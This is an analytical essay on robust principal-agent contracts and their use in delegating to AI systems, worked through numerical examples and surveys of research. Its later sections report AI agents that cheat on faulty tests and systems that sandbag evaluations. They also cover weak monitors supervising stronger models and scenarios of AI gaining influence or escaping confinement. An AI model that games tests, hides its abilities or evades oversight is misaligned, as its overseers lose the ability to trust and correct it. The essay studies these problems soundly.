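Carroll treats a private benefit as a negative cost. Adding b to the cost of every action doesn't change the agent's choices, and it makes the lowest possible cost zero again. The known action then costs 10 + b, and the original formula gives the guarantee:

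(√90 − √(10 + b))², with share √((10 + b)/90).

Let b be 30. With a share of 1/3, the known action is worth 20 to the agent, so he would rather take an action that produces nothing but gives him a private benefit of 30. With a share of 2/3, the known action is worth 50 to him. An action with a private benefit of 30 then attracts him only if it also pays him at least 20. It must therefore produce at least 30, which leaves the principal at least 10.

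Private benefits lower the principal's guarantee most per unit when they are small. When the agent's share is 1/3, the principal earns two units of profit for each unit of pay. Each unit of private benefit, b, replaces a unit of pay and loses her those two units of profit, so the first unit of b lowers her guarantee by about 2.

The guarantee reaches zero when b is 80, because even an agent who kept all the output would get only 80 from the known action. No share could make that action worth more to him than the private benefit. Carroll says the model is unsuitable where private benefits could be very large, as when the agent might steal all the output. An agent who produces 90 at a cost of 10 and then steals it has a private benefit of 80.

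The principal does better if she knows what form the agent's private benefit takes. Suppose she fears only theft, and stolen output is worth half as much to the agent as to her. If she pays him half of output, he gains nothing by stealing, and her guarantee is 35. If she knew only that private benefits could reach 35, the most he could net by stealing the known action's output (45 − 10), her guarantee would be about 8.

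### Harm that output leaves out

Now suppose that an unknown action can also do the principal harm worth up to H, which output doesn't record. When the agent's share was 1/3, the principal's worst case was a free action with expected output just above 60. The agent neither gains nor loses from the harm, so he would still take that action if it also did harm of H, and the guarantee is 40 − H.

No payment rule can reduce this loss, because two actions with the same cost and the same distribution over output are worth the same to the agent under every contract, even if only one of them is harmful. Under any contract that gives him a reason to work, he could prefer some unknown action, and that action could be harmful, so the guarantee of every such contract falls by H. The best share is still 1/3, but once H exceeds 40 the principal does better not to hire. Drawing the share at random, as described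 earlier, would raise that limit to about 51.

Novikov notes that a linear contract ties the principal's payoff to the agent's, but it ties only the part of her payoff that the contract measures. Even selling the project to an agent who could afford to pay 80 would leave the principal with 80 − H.

The table gives the guarantee for each problem taken separately, with the best share in brackets.

| Size of L, b or H | Measured losses (L) | Private benefits (b) | Unmeasured harm (H) |
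|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 (0.33) | 40 (0.33) | 40 (0.33) |
| 20 | 33.7 (0.30) | 16.1 (0.58) | 20 (0.33) |
| 40 | 27.9 (0.28) | 5.8 (0.75) | 0 |
| 80 | 17.5 (0.24) | 0 | Better not to hire |
| 160 | 0 | Better not to hire | Better not to hire |

The best share to give the agent falls as measured losses grow, because a larger share also raises the pay for producing nothing. It rises as private benefits grow, because the agent needs a larger stake in output to offset them. A principal who suspects a problem but doesn't know which of the two she has can't tell whether to raise or lower the share.

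### What measurement restores

If the principal can observe the harm and put a value on it, she can subtract it from output and treat it as a measured loss. When H is 40, the best contract pays the agent about 28% of (output − harm + 40), and the guarantee rises from zero to 27.9. The guarantee stays positive as long as H is below 160.

A simpler contract that pays a third of output, but nothing if harm occurs, does not deter harm when output is zero, because the agent then has no pay to lose. For example, he could take a free gamble that produces 180 a third of the time and otherwise produces nothing and does harm of 40. On average, the gamble earns him 20 and leaves the principal only 13.3. Under the better contract, he gets about 11 for producing nothing and loses all of it if he also does the full harm.

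Measurement errors that average zero for every action don't change the agent's expected pay under a linear contract, so they don't change his choice. But if he can inflate the measure by up to e, the effect is the same as unmeasured harm of e.

A measure that is right on average across all actions can also mislead, because the agent picks the action that scores well. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies a measure equal to the true goal plus a random error. With normally distributed errors, aiming for high scores does little damage. If extreme errors are more common than extreme values of the goal, higher scores can go with worse results among the top scores.

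### Work with an unmeasured part

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) asked how to pay someone whose job includes tasks that nobody can measure. Their main example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills tested, and thought a fixed wage would be better.

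In their model, the principal knows the agent's costs and what his effort is worth, but she may not observe the benefit itself. The agent doesn't dislike all work, so he will do a certain amount for a fixed wage and divide it between tasks as the principal asks.

Suppose a homeowner hires a builder and can measure whether he finishes on time but not whether he is careful. The job is worth the hours he spends on care multiplied by the hours he spends on speed, and he will work 10 hours for a fixed wage. If he splits them equally, the job is worth 25. Any bonus for speed makes an hour of speed worth more to him than an hour of care, so he spends no time on care and the job is worth nothing. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage is best whenever the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, even if the builder is risk-neutral.

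This result is extreme because an hour on one task is a perfect substitute for an hour on the other. Suppose instead that each extra hour a teacher spends on tested skills displaces half an hour on untested ones. If an hour on either is equally valuable and risk doesn't matter, the reward for the tested skill should be half its value. If an hour on the untested skill is worth more than twice as much as an hour on the tested one, the reward should be negative. But if teaching one skill makes it easier to teach the other, the reward should exceed the value of the tested skill alone. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies this multitask theory to AI systems.

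Giving the agent ownership of an asset can replace measuring the harm he does to it. An employee with a strong sales incentive may damage the reputation of the outlet he manages, but a franchisee who owns the outlet bears that loss himself. Holmstrom and Milgrom report that franchisees of fast-food chains kept at least 90% of sales, while managers of company-owned outlets typically had no explicit incentive pay. In the running example, if an unmeasured harm fell entirely on something the agent owned, it would be part of his cost and the guarantee would return to 40.

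In the robust calculation, unmeasured harm left the best share at 1/3 because the running example's agent does nothing useful without incentive pay. The case for weak incentives depends on an agent who would do some useful work anyway. Suppose the agent in the example would also willingly produce 30 for no reward. Without incentive pay, he has no reason to prefer a harmful action, so the principal can count on 30 however large H is. The share of 1/3 guarantees her 40 − H, so she should drop the incentive once H exceeds 10.

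The case for flat pay relies on an indifferent agent doing what the principal prefers. If some unknown action were worth even slightly more to him than the useful one, he would take it, and flat pay would guarantee nothing. A principal who fears private benefits therefore has a reason to strengthen incentives. If the principal also fears unmeasured harm, which can be a reason to offer no incentives at all, adjusting pay can't resolve the conflict.

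### Robust contracts with imperfect measures

*Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* extends the robust theory to multitask work. As in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the principal pays according to signals and may not observe her own benefit. The signals can be biased, as when a test overstates what pupils have learned, as long as the principal knows the average score that each level of effort produces. The paper describes this knowledge as crucial, but she can't have it for an action she has never thought of. The model also assumes that every task has a signal, so it doesn't cover a builder whose care no signal reflects.

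In the product-testing model of Liu and colleagues, the company at least knows how large the errors in its measure tend to be. When the default value is low enough, a contract guarantees a positive fraction of the possible profit only if the engineer tests exactly the features worth testing. If he skipped one barely worth testing, the company would get none of the small profit available.

Agents can also tamper with a measure after the work is done. *Ex-post moral hazard and manipulation-proof contracts* (2021) shows that preventing all manipulation may not be worthwhile. In one of its cases, a contract that never tempts the agent to manipulate can't let pay jump or rise by more than one unit for each unit of the reported result. A bonus violates both conditions, yet it can induce more effort than any manipulation-proof contract, and it is the better choice when the results that would tempt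 the agent to cheat are unlikely. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that the best incentive balances the extra work against the resources wasted on manipulation.

None of these models allows an unknown action to do harm that the signals miss.

### Limiting what the agent may do

A principal can also make the desired work more attractive by forbidding the alternatives. Holmstrom and Milgrom illustrate this with private business during working hours. Suppose each hour of the agent's work is worth 10 to the principal, and t hours of private business are worth 16t − t² to the agent. Each hour of private business replaces an hour of work for the principal.

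If his commission is 6 an hour, he spends 5 hours on private business and gains 55, while the principal's task loses 50. Allowing it raises their combined payoff by 5, which they can divide through his fixed pay. If his commission is only 2, he spends 7 hours on private business and gains 63, while the principal's task loses 70, so she should ban it. Agents with strong incentives should therefore have more freedom. When performance is hard to measure, incentives should be weak and there should be more rules, which is how Holmstrom and Milgrom explain the rigidity of bureaucracies.

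They also suggest giving one employee all the tasks that are easy to measure and another employee the rest, so that the first can have strong incentives without neglecting anything. This isn't always possible, since the same worker often has to produce both quickly and carefully.

The principal can also check what the agent did. In *Contract Design Beyond Hidden-Actions* (2024), she recommends an action, inspects at a cost and withholds the agent's pay if she finds that he did something else. In the running example, suppose output can't exceed 180, the agent's share is 1/3, and she checks with probability 2/3 whether he took the known action. If he takes any other action, his share is at most 60 and he keeps it only a third of the time, so he gets at most 20 on average, which is no more than the known action is worth to him. If he gets no private benefits, she is sure of 60 minus the cost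 of the checks, however large H is.

The principal only has to recognise the action she recommended, so the checks deter even actions she has never imagined. They also deter improvements, because an agent who found a free way to produce 180 would have no reason to use it.

Economists have also studied worst-case rules for what an agent may do when the principal can't pay him. In *Delegation without Priors* (2026), the principal doesn't know how likely each state of the world is and chooses a set of permitted actions, possibly at random. *Prior-Free Delegation* (2026) also lets her randomize the outcome of the agent's choice, which can deter a choice without a fine. For example, if the agent's loss is the squared distance between the outcome and the one he wants, an agent who wants 50 loses 100 from a coin toss between 40 and 60, even though the average outcome is 50.

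In *Prior-Free Delegation*, the principal knows the agent's preferences, and in both models she knows which actions she is permitting. A list of permitted actions excludes unknown actions only if she can enforce it. Even then, she may be wrong about what a permitted action leads to, as in the model of Dumav and Khan.

The next table compares the remedies in the running example when unknown actions can cause up to 40 in harm and the agent gets no private benefits.

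| Remedy | What it requires | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| A share of 1/3 and nothing else | Nothing further | 0 |
| Pay a share of total value | Observing and valuing every harm | 27.9 |
| The same, with the agent liable for 20 | An agent who has 20 to lose | 47.9 |
| Make the agent own whatever he might harm | An asset that he can own | 40 |
| Check the action two times in three | Recognising the known action | 60, minus the cost of checks |
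| Permit only the known action, with a share of 1/9 | Complete enforcement | 80, minus the cost of enforcement |
| Don't hire | Nothing | 0 |

Under the remedies with the highest guarantees, the principal gives up the benefit of whatever the agent knows that she doesn't. She loses little if the known action is already good, but this defeats the purpose of hiring someone for his ideas. Paying for total value leaves him free to choose his actions, provided that she can list the harms in advance and limit their size. If she can do neither, and can't confine him to work she understands, whether she should hire him depends on what she could earn without him. For example, a principal who could make 15 on her own should hire him at a share of 1/3 only if she is confident that the unmeasured harm can't exceed 25.

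## Whether the theory helps in delegating to AI systems, 2018 to 2026

Someone who gives a task to an AI system often sees only the result and may not know everything the system could do to produce it. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield 2019, first circulated in 2018) compares the system's reward function to an incomplete contract. A reward function is the formula that scores the system's behaviour, usually in training. Designers leave things out of a reward function for much the same reasons that people leave things out of contracts. They don't think of some possibilities, others take too much work to spell out, and nobody knows how to check still others. Designers may also leave gaps on purpose and plan to fill them later.

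Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss a robot that earns reward for carrying boxes across a room. It learned the task in an empty room, and now a vase stands in its path. The reward function doesn't cover vases, so the robot knocks the vase over. A human worker paid by the box would walk around it, because her contract has implied terms. If she broke the vase, she might have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed.

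They conclude that AI systems will need to predict what a community would condemn and treat it as a cost. A fixed list of norms wouldn't be enough, since nobody would mind a broken vase if the boxes held urgent medical supplies. In the running example, a harm no longer lowers the guarantee of 40 if the agent counts it fully as his own cost, as he would if he owned the vase.

### Rewards that leave something out

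Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, ask how much damage an incomplete reward can do. In their model, a person values several features of the world, limited resources force trade-offs between them, and the reward counts only some of these features.

One of their examples is a system that recommends content. Its designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can't add up to more than 100. The reward counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1, diversity and well-being start at 7, and none of them can fall below zero. As the system shifts resources toward revenue and engagement, total value rises from 16 to 20, when all four equal 5, and then falls to about 14, when diversity and well-being reach zero.

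The loss is small here because the omitted features can't go below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that full optimisation eventually pushes total value below any given level if at least one omitted feature can fall far enough. This requires that, for every level of value, the feasible states that reach it form a compact set. Roughly, a large enough change in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable. The condition holds, for example, if further increases in each feature add less and less value relative to the resources they use.

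In the running example, the agent could cause unmeasured harm but had nothing to gain from it. In this model the system does gain from it, because cutting a feature omitted from the reward frees resources for the rewarded ones.

If the system might also waste resources, the max-min choice is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this unsatisfying and then assume the system wastes nothing. The designer can then reward the features that matter most at the margin and change the reward before the system goes too far. In the example, she would reward revenue and engagement until all four features equal 5, then stop. But she has to observe and value the features the reward omits. The system must also change the world slowly enough for her to react, and must not resist a new reward.

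### Whether more capable agents are more dangerous

In 2019, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a future in which AI systems become very good at pursuing goals that are easy to measure. Police forces might reduce complaints instead of crime, for example, and some systems might seek influence for its own sake until people lost control. The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that this scenario doesn't fit what economists know about agents.

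Hanson lists many things that make agents harder to manage, such as hidden actions, noisy results and easy coordination between agents, but he doesn't include intelligence. Economic models usually assume perfectly rational agents, and the losses in them are still modest. He suggests that a twelve-year-old monarch isn't obviously worse off with more capable ministers. He puts the burden of argument on those who think AI will be radically different.

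Stuart Armstrong answered in *And the AI would have got away with it too* that losses are modest only where institutions or rivals can stop agents from abusing their position. Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson gave a longer reply in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020). Christiano had told them that his scenario needs only ordinary agency rents (what agents earn beyond the minimum needed to hire them). AI systems could accumulate these rents and use them to gain influence, which agency models don't cover.

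Carlier and Davidson also consider accidents in which a system does something catastrophic that its designer never thought of. Most agency models rule out such accidents by assuming that the principal knows every action. After an extensive search, Carlier and Davidson found only two papers with a principal less rational than the agent. They doubted that adding unawareness to the models would help, because a model with a catastrophic unknown action would produce only the catastrophe that the modeller had put in.

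Hanson responded that real agents often do things their principals haven't thought of, and that economists would have had good reason to include this in their models if leaving it out had made the models fail. He added that supply and demand is a useful model even though its conclusions follow directly from its assumptions. Carlier and Davidson accepted that unawareness on the scale they had in mind would be unusual, but thought it could result from a sudden, very large gap in intelligence.

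Carroll's model includes the principal they found missing, one who doesn't know the agent's actions, and its conclusion is not obvious. In the model, a more capable agent is one with more actions. In the running example, where the agent gets 1/3 of output, extra actions can reduce the principal's profit from 60 to 40, but no further. This supports Hanson if output reflects everything the agent does. A monarch who gives a minister a third of the kingdom's revenue has some protection against clever ways of neglecting the job, but none against a minister who takes the throne. Carlier and Davidson point out that guards have killed kings, and suggest studying how rulers protected themselves.

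### Contracts for AI services

Much of the recent work treats the company that supplies an AI system as the agent. Customers often pay by the token, a small unit of text, so a provider can earn more by giving longer answers or save money by secretly using a cheaper model. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) notes that customers can hardly detect such a switch from the answers alone, and proposes paying for performance. But evaluation is noisy, so a provider that uses the better model may still get a low score. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (2026) covers services with no fixed end, such as subscriptions. The best contracts for these services use a likelihood ratio that is updated as results come in.

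In *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, Sreenivas and Larson (2026) let the agent choose both a language model and how many tokens to use. Each extra token improves the answer by less than the one before. The principal sees only the answer's quality and pays a share α of the answer's value. If τ is the share at which a model first becomes worth using, the best share for that model is √τ.

Suppose the only model can produce at most 90 and its τ is 1/9. The agent then produces 90 − 10/α, so the principal keeps (1 − α)(90 − 10/α). This formula matches her guarantee in the running example, so the best share is again 1/3, which leaves her 40. Here, though, 40 is her actual expected payoff, because she knows every model and its cost.

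Suppose the agent also has a cheaper model that can produce at most 60 and has a τ of 1/25. At a share of 1/3, the cheaper model is worth 12.5 to him and the better one is worth 9, so he uses the cheaper one and the principal gets about 35. He would switch to the better model only at a share of about 0.6, which would leave her 29. Her best option is to accept the cheaper model and pay him a share of 1/5, which leaves her 38.

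Secretly substituting a cheaper model is the kind of unknown action that the robust theory was designed to handle. Carroll's bound would hold even if the principal had never heard of the cheaper model. The better model is worth 9 to the agent at a share of 1/3, so she would be sure of at least 18 whatever other models he had.

Sreenivas and Larson fitted their model to six pairs of publicly available language models, using mathematics and general knowledge questions. A simulated principal and agent, each learning by trial and error, settled on a contract and response close to those predicted. This supports the calculation but doesn't show that linear pay is better than other forms, since Sreenivas and Larson looked only for the best linear contract.

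### Unknown abilities and unknown preferences

*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) comes closer to Carroll's problem. Its principal knows neither what an AI system wants nor which actions it can take. The system can hide abilities by deliberately doing badly in tests, which is known as sandbagging, but it can't fake abilities it lacks.

In the main example, the principal tests a system and then decides which actions to permit. If more capable systems are also less biased, she can do as well as if she knew everything about them, because she can give more freedom to systems that do well on the test, and weaker systems can't imitate them. If more capable systems are more biased, she would want to restrict them more, so they would hide their ability. Testing is then useless, and she should permit the same actions whatever the result.

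Bergemann and colleagues also study a weak but trusted monitor that supervises a stronger system. Suppose the right answer is a number between 0 and 100 and the principal's loss is the squared error. The strong system may aim 30 too high, and the monitor's preferred answer is always 10 too high. If the monitor can only approve or block the strong system, it approves, and the loss is 900 when the strong system is biased and zero otherwise. If the monitor can set the strong system's rewards, the answer is always 10 too high and the loss is 100. Letting the monitor set rewards is therefore better when the chance that the strong system is biased is above 1 in 9.

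Their principal still knows much more than Carroll's, because she has a complete, finite list of the actions that any system might take and knows the probability of facing each type of system. Bergemann and colleagues leave Carroll's kind of robustness to future work, and Dütting and colleagues name vast and changing sets of actions as an open problem in contracts for AI agents. No published work seems to apply Carroll's theorem directly to an AI system.

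### Whether AI systems respond to incentives

Carroll's bound relies on the agent choosing whatever pays him best. This is a reasonable assumption about a company selling AI services, and *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) reports that several prominent providers now promote pricing based on results. It is less clear that a language model responds to payment. In the experiments in *Artificial Effort* (2026), promising a model money in its instructions had no significant effect on its performance. The paper attributes this to a model using the same amount of computation on a query whatever payment it is promised. That explanation fits models that reason at length less well, because they can use more or fewer tokens on an answer.

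Other experiments have found that models do respond to incentives. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) cites several in which models behaved differently depending on the contract or on what others could observe. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) recommends measuring how strongly a particular system responds before relying on a contract.

A small departure from the agent's best choice does little damage under a linear contract. *Contract Design Under Approximate Best Responses* (2025) studies agents who may choose any action within δ of their best payoff. In the running example, such an agent with a share of 1/3 might accept a payoff of 20 − δ instead of 20, which lowers the principal's guarantee from 40 to 40 − 2δ. A system that pursues something unrelated to its reward could have a very large δ, and then the guarantee is worthless. A system may also misjudge what its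 actions will lead to. *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026) shows how a principal can learn which mistaken model an agent has of its surroundings, if she starts with a finite list that includes that model.

### Models that cheat on tests

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), Sumer Vaid gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty. The agents could submit correct code that failed this test, report the fault, or break the instructions by writing code that passed it.

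Of the agents working alone, 7% broke the rule. Of those in teams, 33% (133 of 408) broke it in the first round, before they could see what their teammates had done. Vaid found that the difference came from a single line in the teams' instructions, which said that any code would be accepted if it passed the tests the agents could see. When agents working alone received the same line, 44% (30 of 68) broke the rule.

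Carroll's guarantee requires the known action to be worth something to the agent. If acceptance is the payment, this experiment violates that assumption, because honest code fails the faulty test and earns nothing. There is then no guarantee, and raising the reward for passing would only make cheating more attractive. Most agents followed the rule anyway, even with the extra line. Carroll's model can't explain that, but Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's implied terms might.

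*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found that rates of cheating ranged from zero, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Claude Opus 4.5 also completed 88.5% of its tasks, so a model can do well on these tasks without cheating.

*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) examined five sets of tasks and found that violation rates generally rose with successive model releases, then fell with GPT-6-Astra and Fable-5.1. The rates depend on how many chances to cheat the tasks offered, so they are weak evidence about the models. Still, the decline counts against the idea that more capable systems must cheat more.

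### What rewards could guarantee in training

In some ways the principal's position is better in AI training than in an ordinary firm. Bergemann and colleagues point out that the designer gives up nothing by granting rewards and can make them as large as she likes. She can also use penalties, so there is no limited liability.

Suppose a system responds to reward as Carroll's agent responds to pay, and has a known action that produces 180 or nothing with equal chance at a cost of 10. If its reward is αy, where y is output, its expected output is at least 90 − 10/α. The designer keeps all the output, so she can make α as large as she likes. The table compares this reward with a bonus for any output of at least 100, set so that the known action earns the same average reward under both.

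| Reward per unit of output (α) | Equivalent bonus | Output guaranteed by the linear reward | Output guaranteed by the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 60 | 60 | 33.3 |
| 1 | 180 | 80 | 44.4 |
| 10 | 1,800 | 89 | 49.4 |

A larger linear reward brings the guarantee as close to 90 as the designer likes, but no bonus raises it above 50, because the system can aim for exactly 100. The theory therefore gives designers a reason to reward the whole value of a result and avoid pass marks. Large linear rewards would also outweigh any bounded private benefit b, since output would be at least 90 − (10 + b)/α. Because the reward can be negative, the designer wouldn't need to know the largest possible loss.

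Linear contracts are also easier to learn by trial and error, which matters when a principal delegates similar tasks many times. Dütting and colleagues report results by Zhu and co-authors on how quickly a principal can approach the best contract. Ignoring constant factors, her average shortfall after a million rounds can be as low as 1% of the highest possible payoff if she uses linear contracts. If she considers every contract over ten possible outputs, no method can guarantee an average shortfall below about 32%. This is because paying slightly too large a share reduces her payoff only slightly, whereas a small change to a nonlinear contract can lead the agent to do something completely different.

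Scaling up the reward does not prevent harm that the reward doesn't measure. If unknown actions can cause unmeasured harm of H, the guarantee is at most 90 − H, however large α is. A designer who doesn't know what a system can do usually can't put a limit on H either. Private benefits may also have no useful limit. *Friend or Foe* (2025), by Fudenberg and Liang, considers an AI that may be completely opposed to its user and so gain from whatever harms her. The reward may also stop when training ends. A system in use then acts on the preferences training left it with, and Bergemann and colleagues describe these preferences as often opaque.

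*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* argues that measurement gets harder as systems gain more tools. Each tool adds a dimension of quality, and so do some pairs of tools. If one pair in five does, 10 tools create 19 dimensions and 100 tools create 1,090. A designer who can check one dimension per tool would cover about half of the dimensions with 10 tools and 9% with 100. These figures may exaggerate the problem, because a check on the final result can cover many combinations at once. In Carroll's model, one measure is enough for the principal only because output includes everything she values.

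Another approach is to treat the measure as uncertain. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains systems against an imagined adversary who chooses the true reward instead of the available actions. In tests across several environments, these systems did better in the worst case than earlier methods. The designer still has to decide how far the true reward could differ from the one she can measure.

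*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) asks when a system is aligned well enough to be trusted with a particular kind of decision. This question suits the robust theory because a principal may be able to limit H for one task even if she can't for everything a system might do. For example, she could let it edit a copy of her software and inspect the changes before using them. The limit then depends on how well she can confine the system and check its work. As Carlier and Davidson point out, economic models of delegation assume that such restrictions hold, so she can't use those models to determine whether an AI system will stay within the restrictions.
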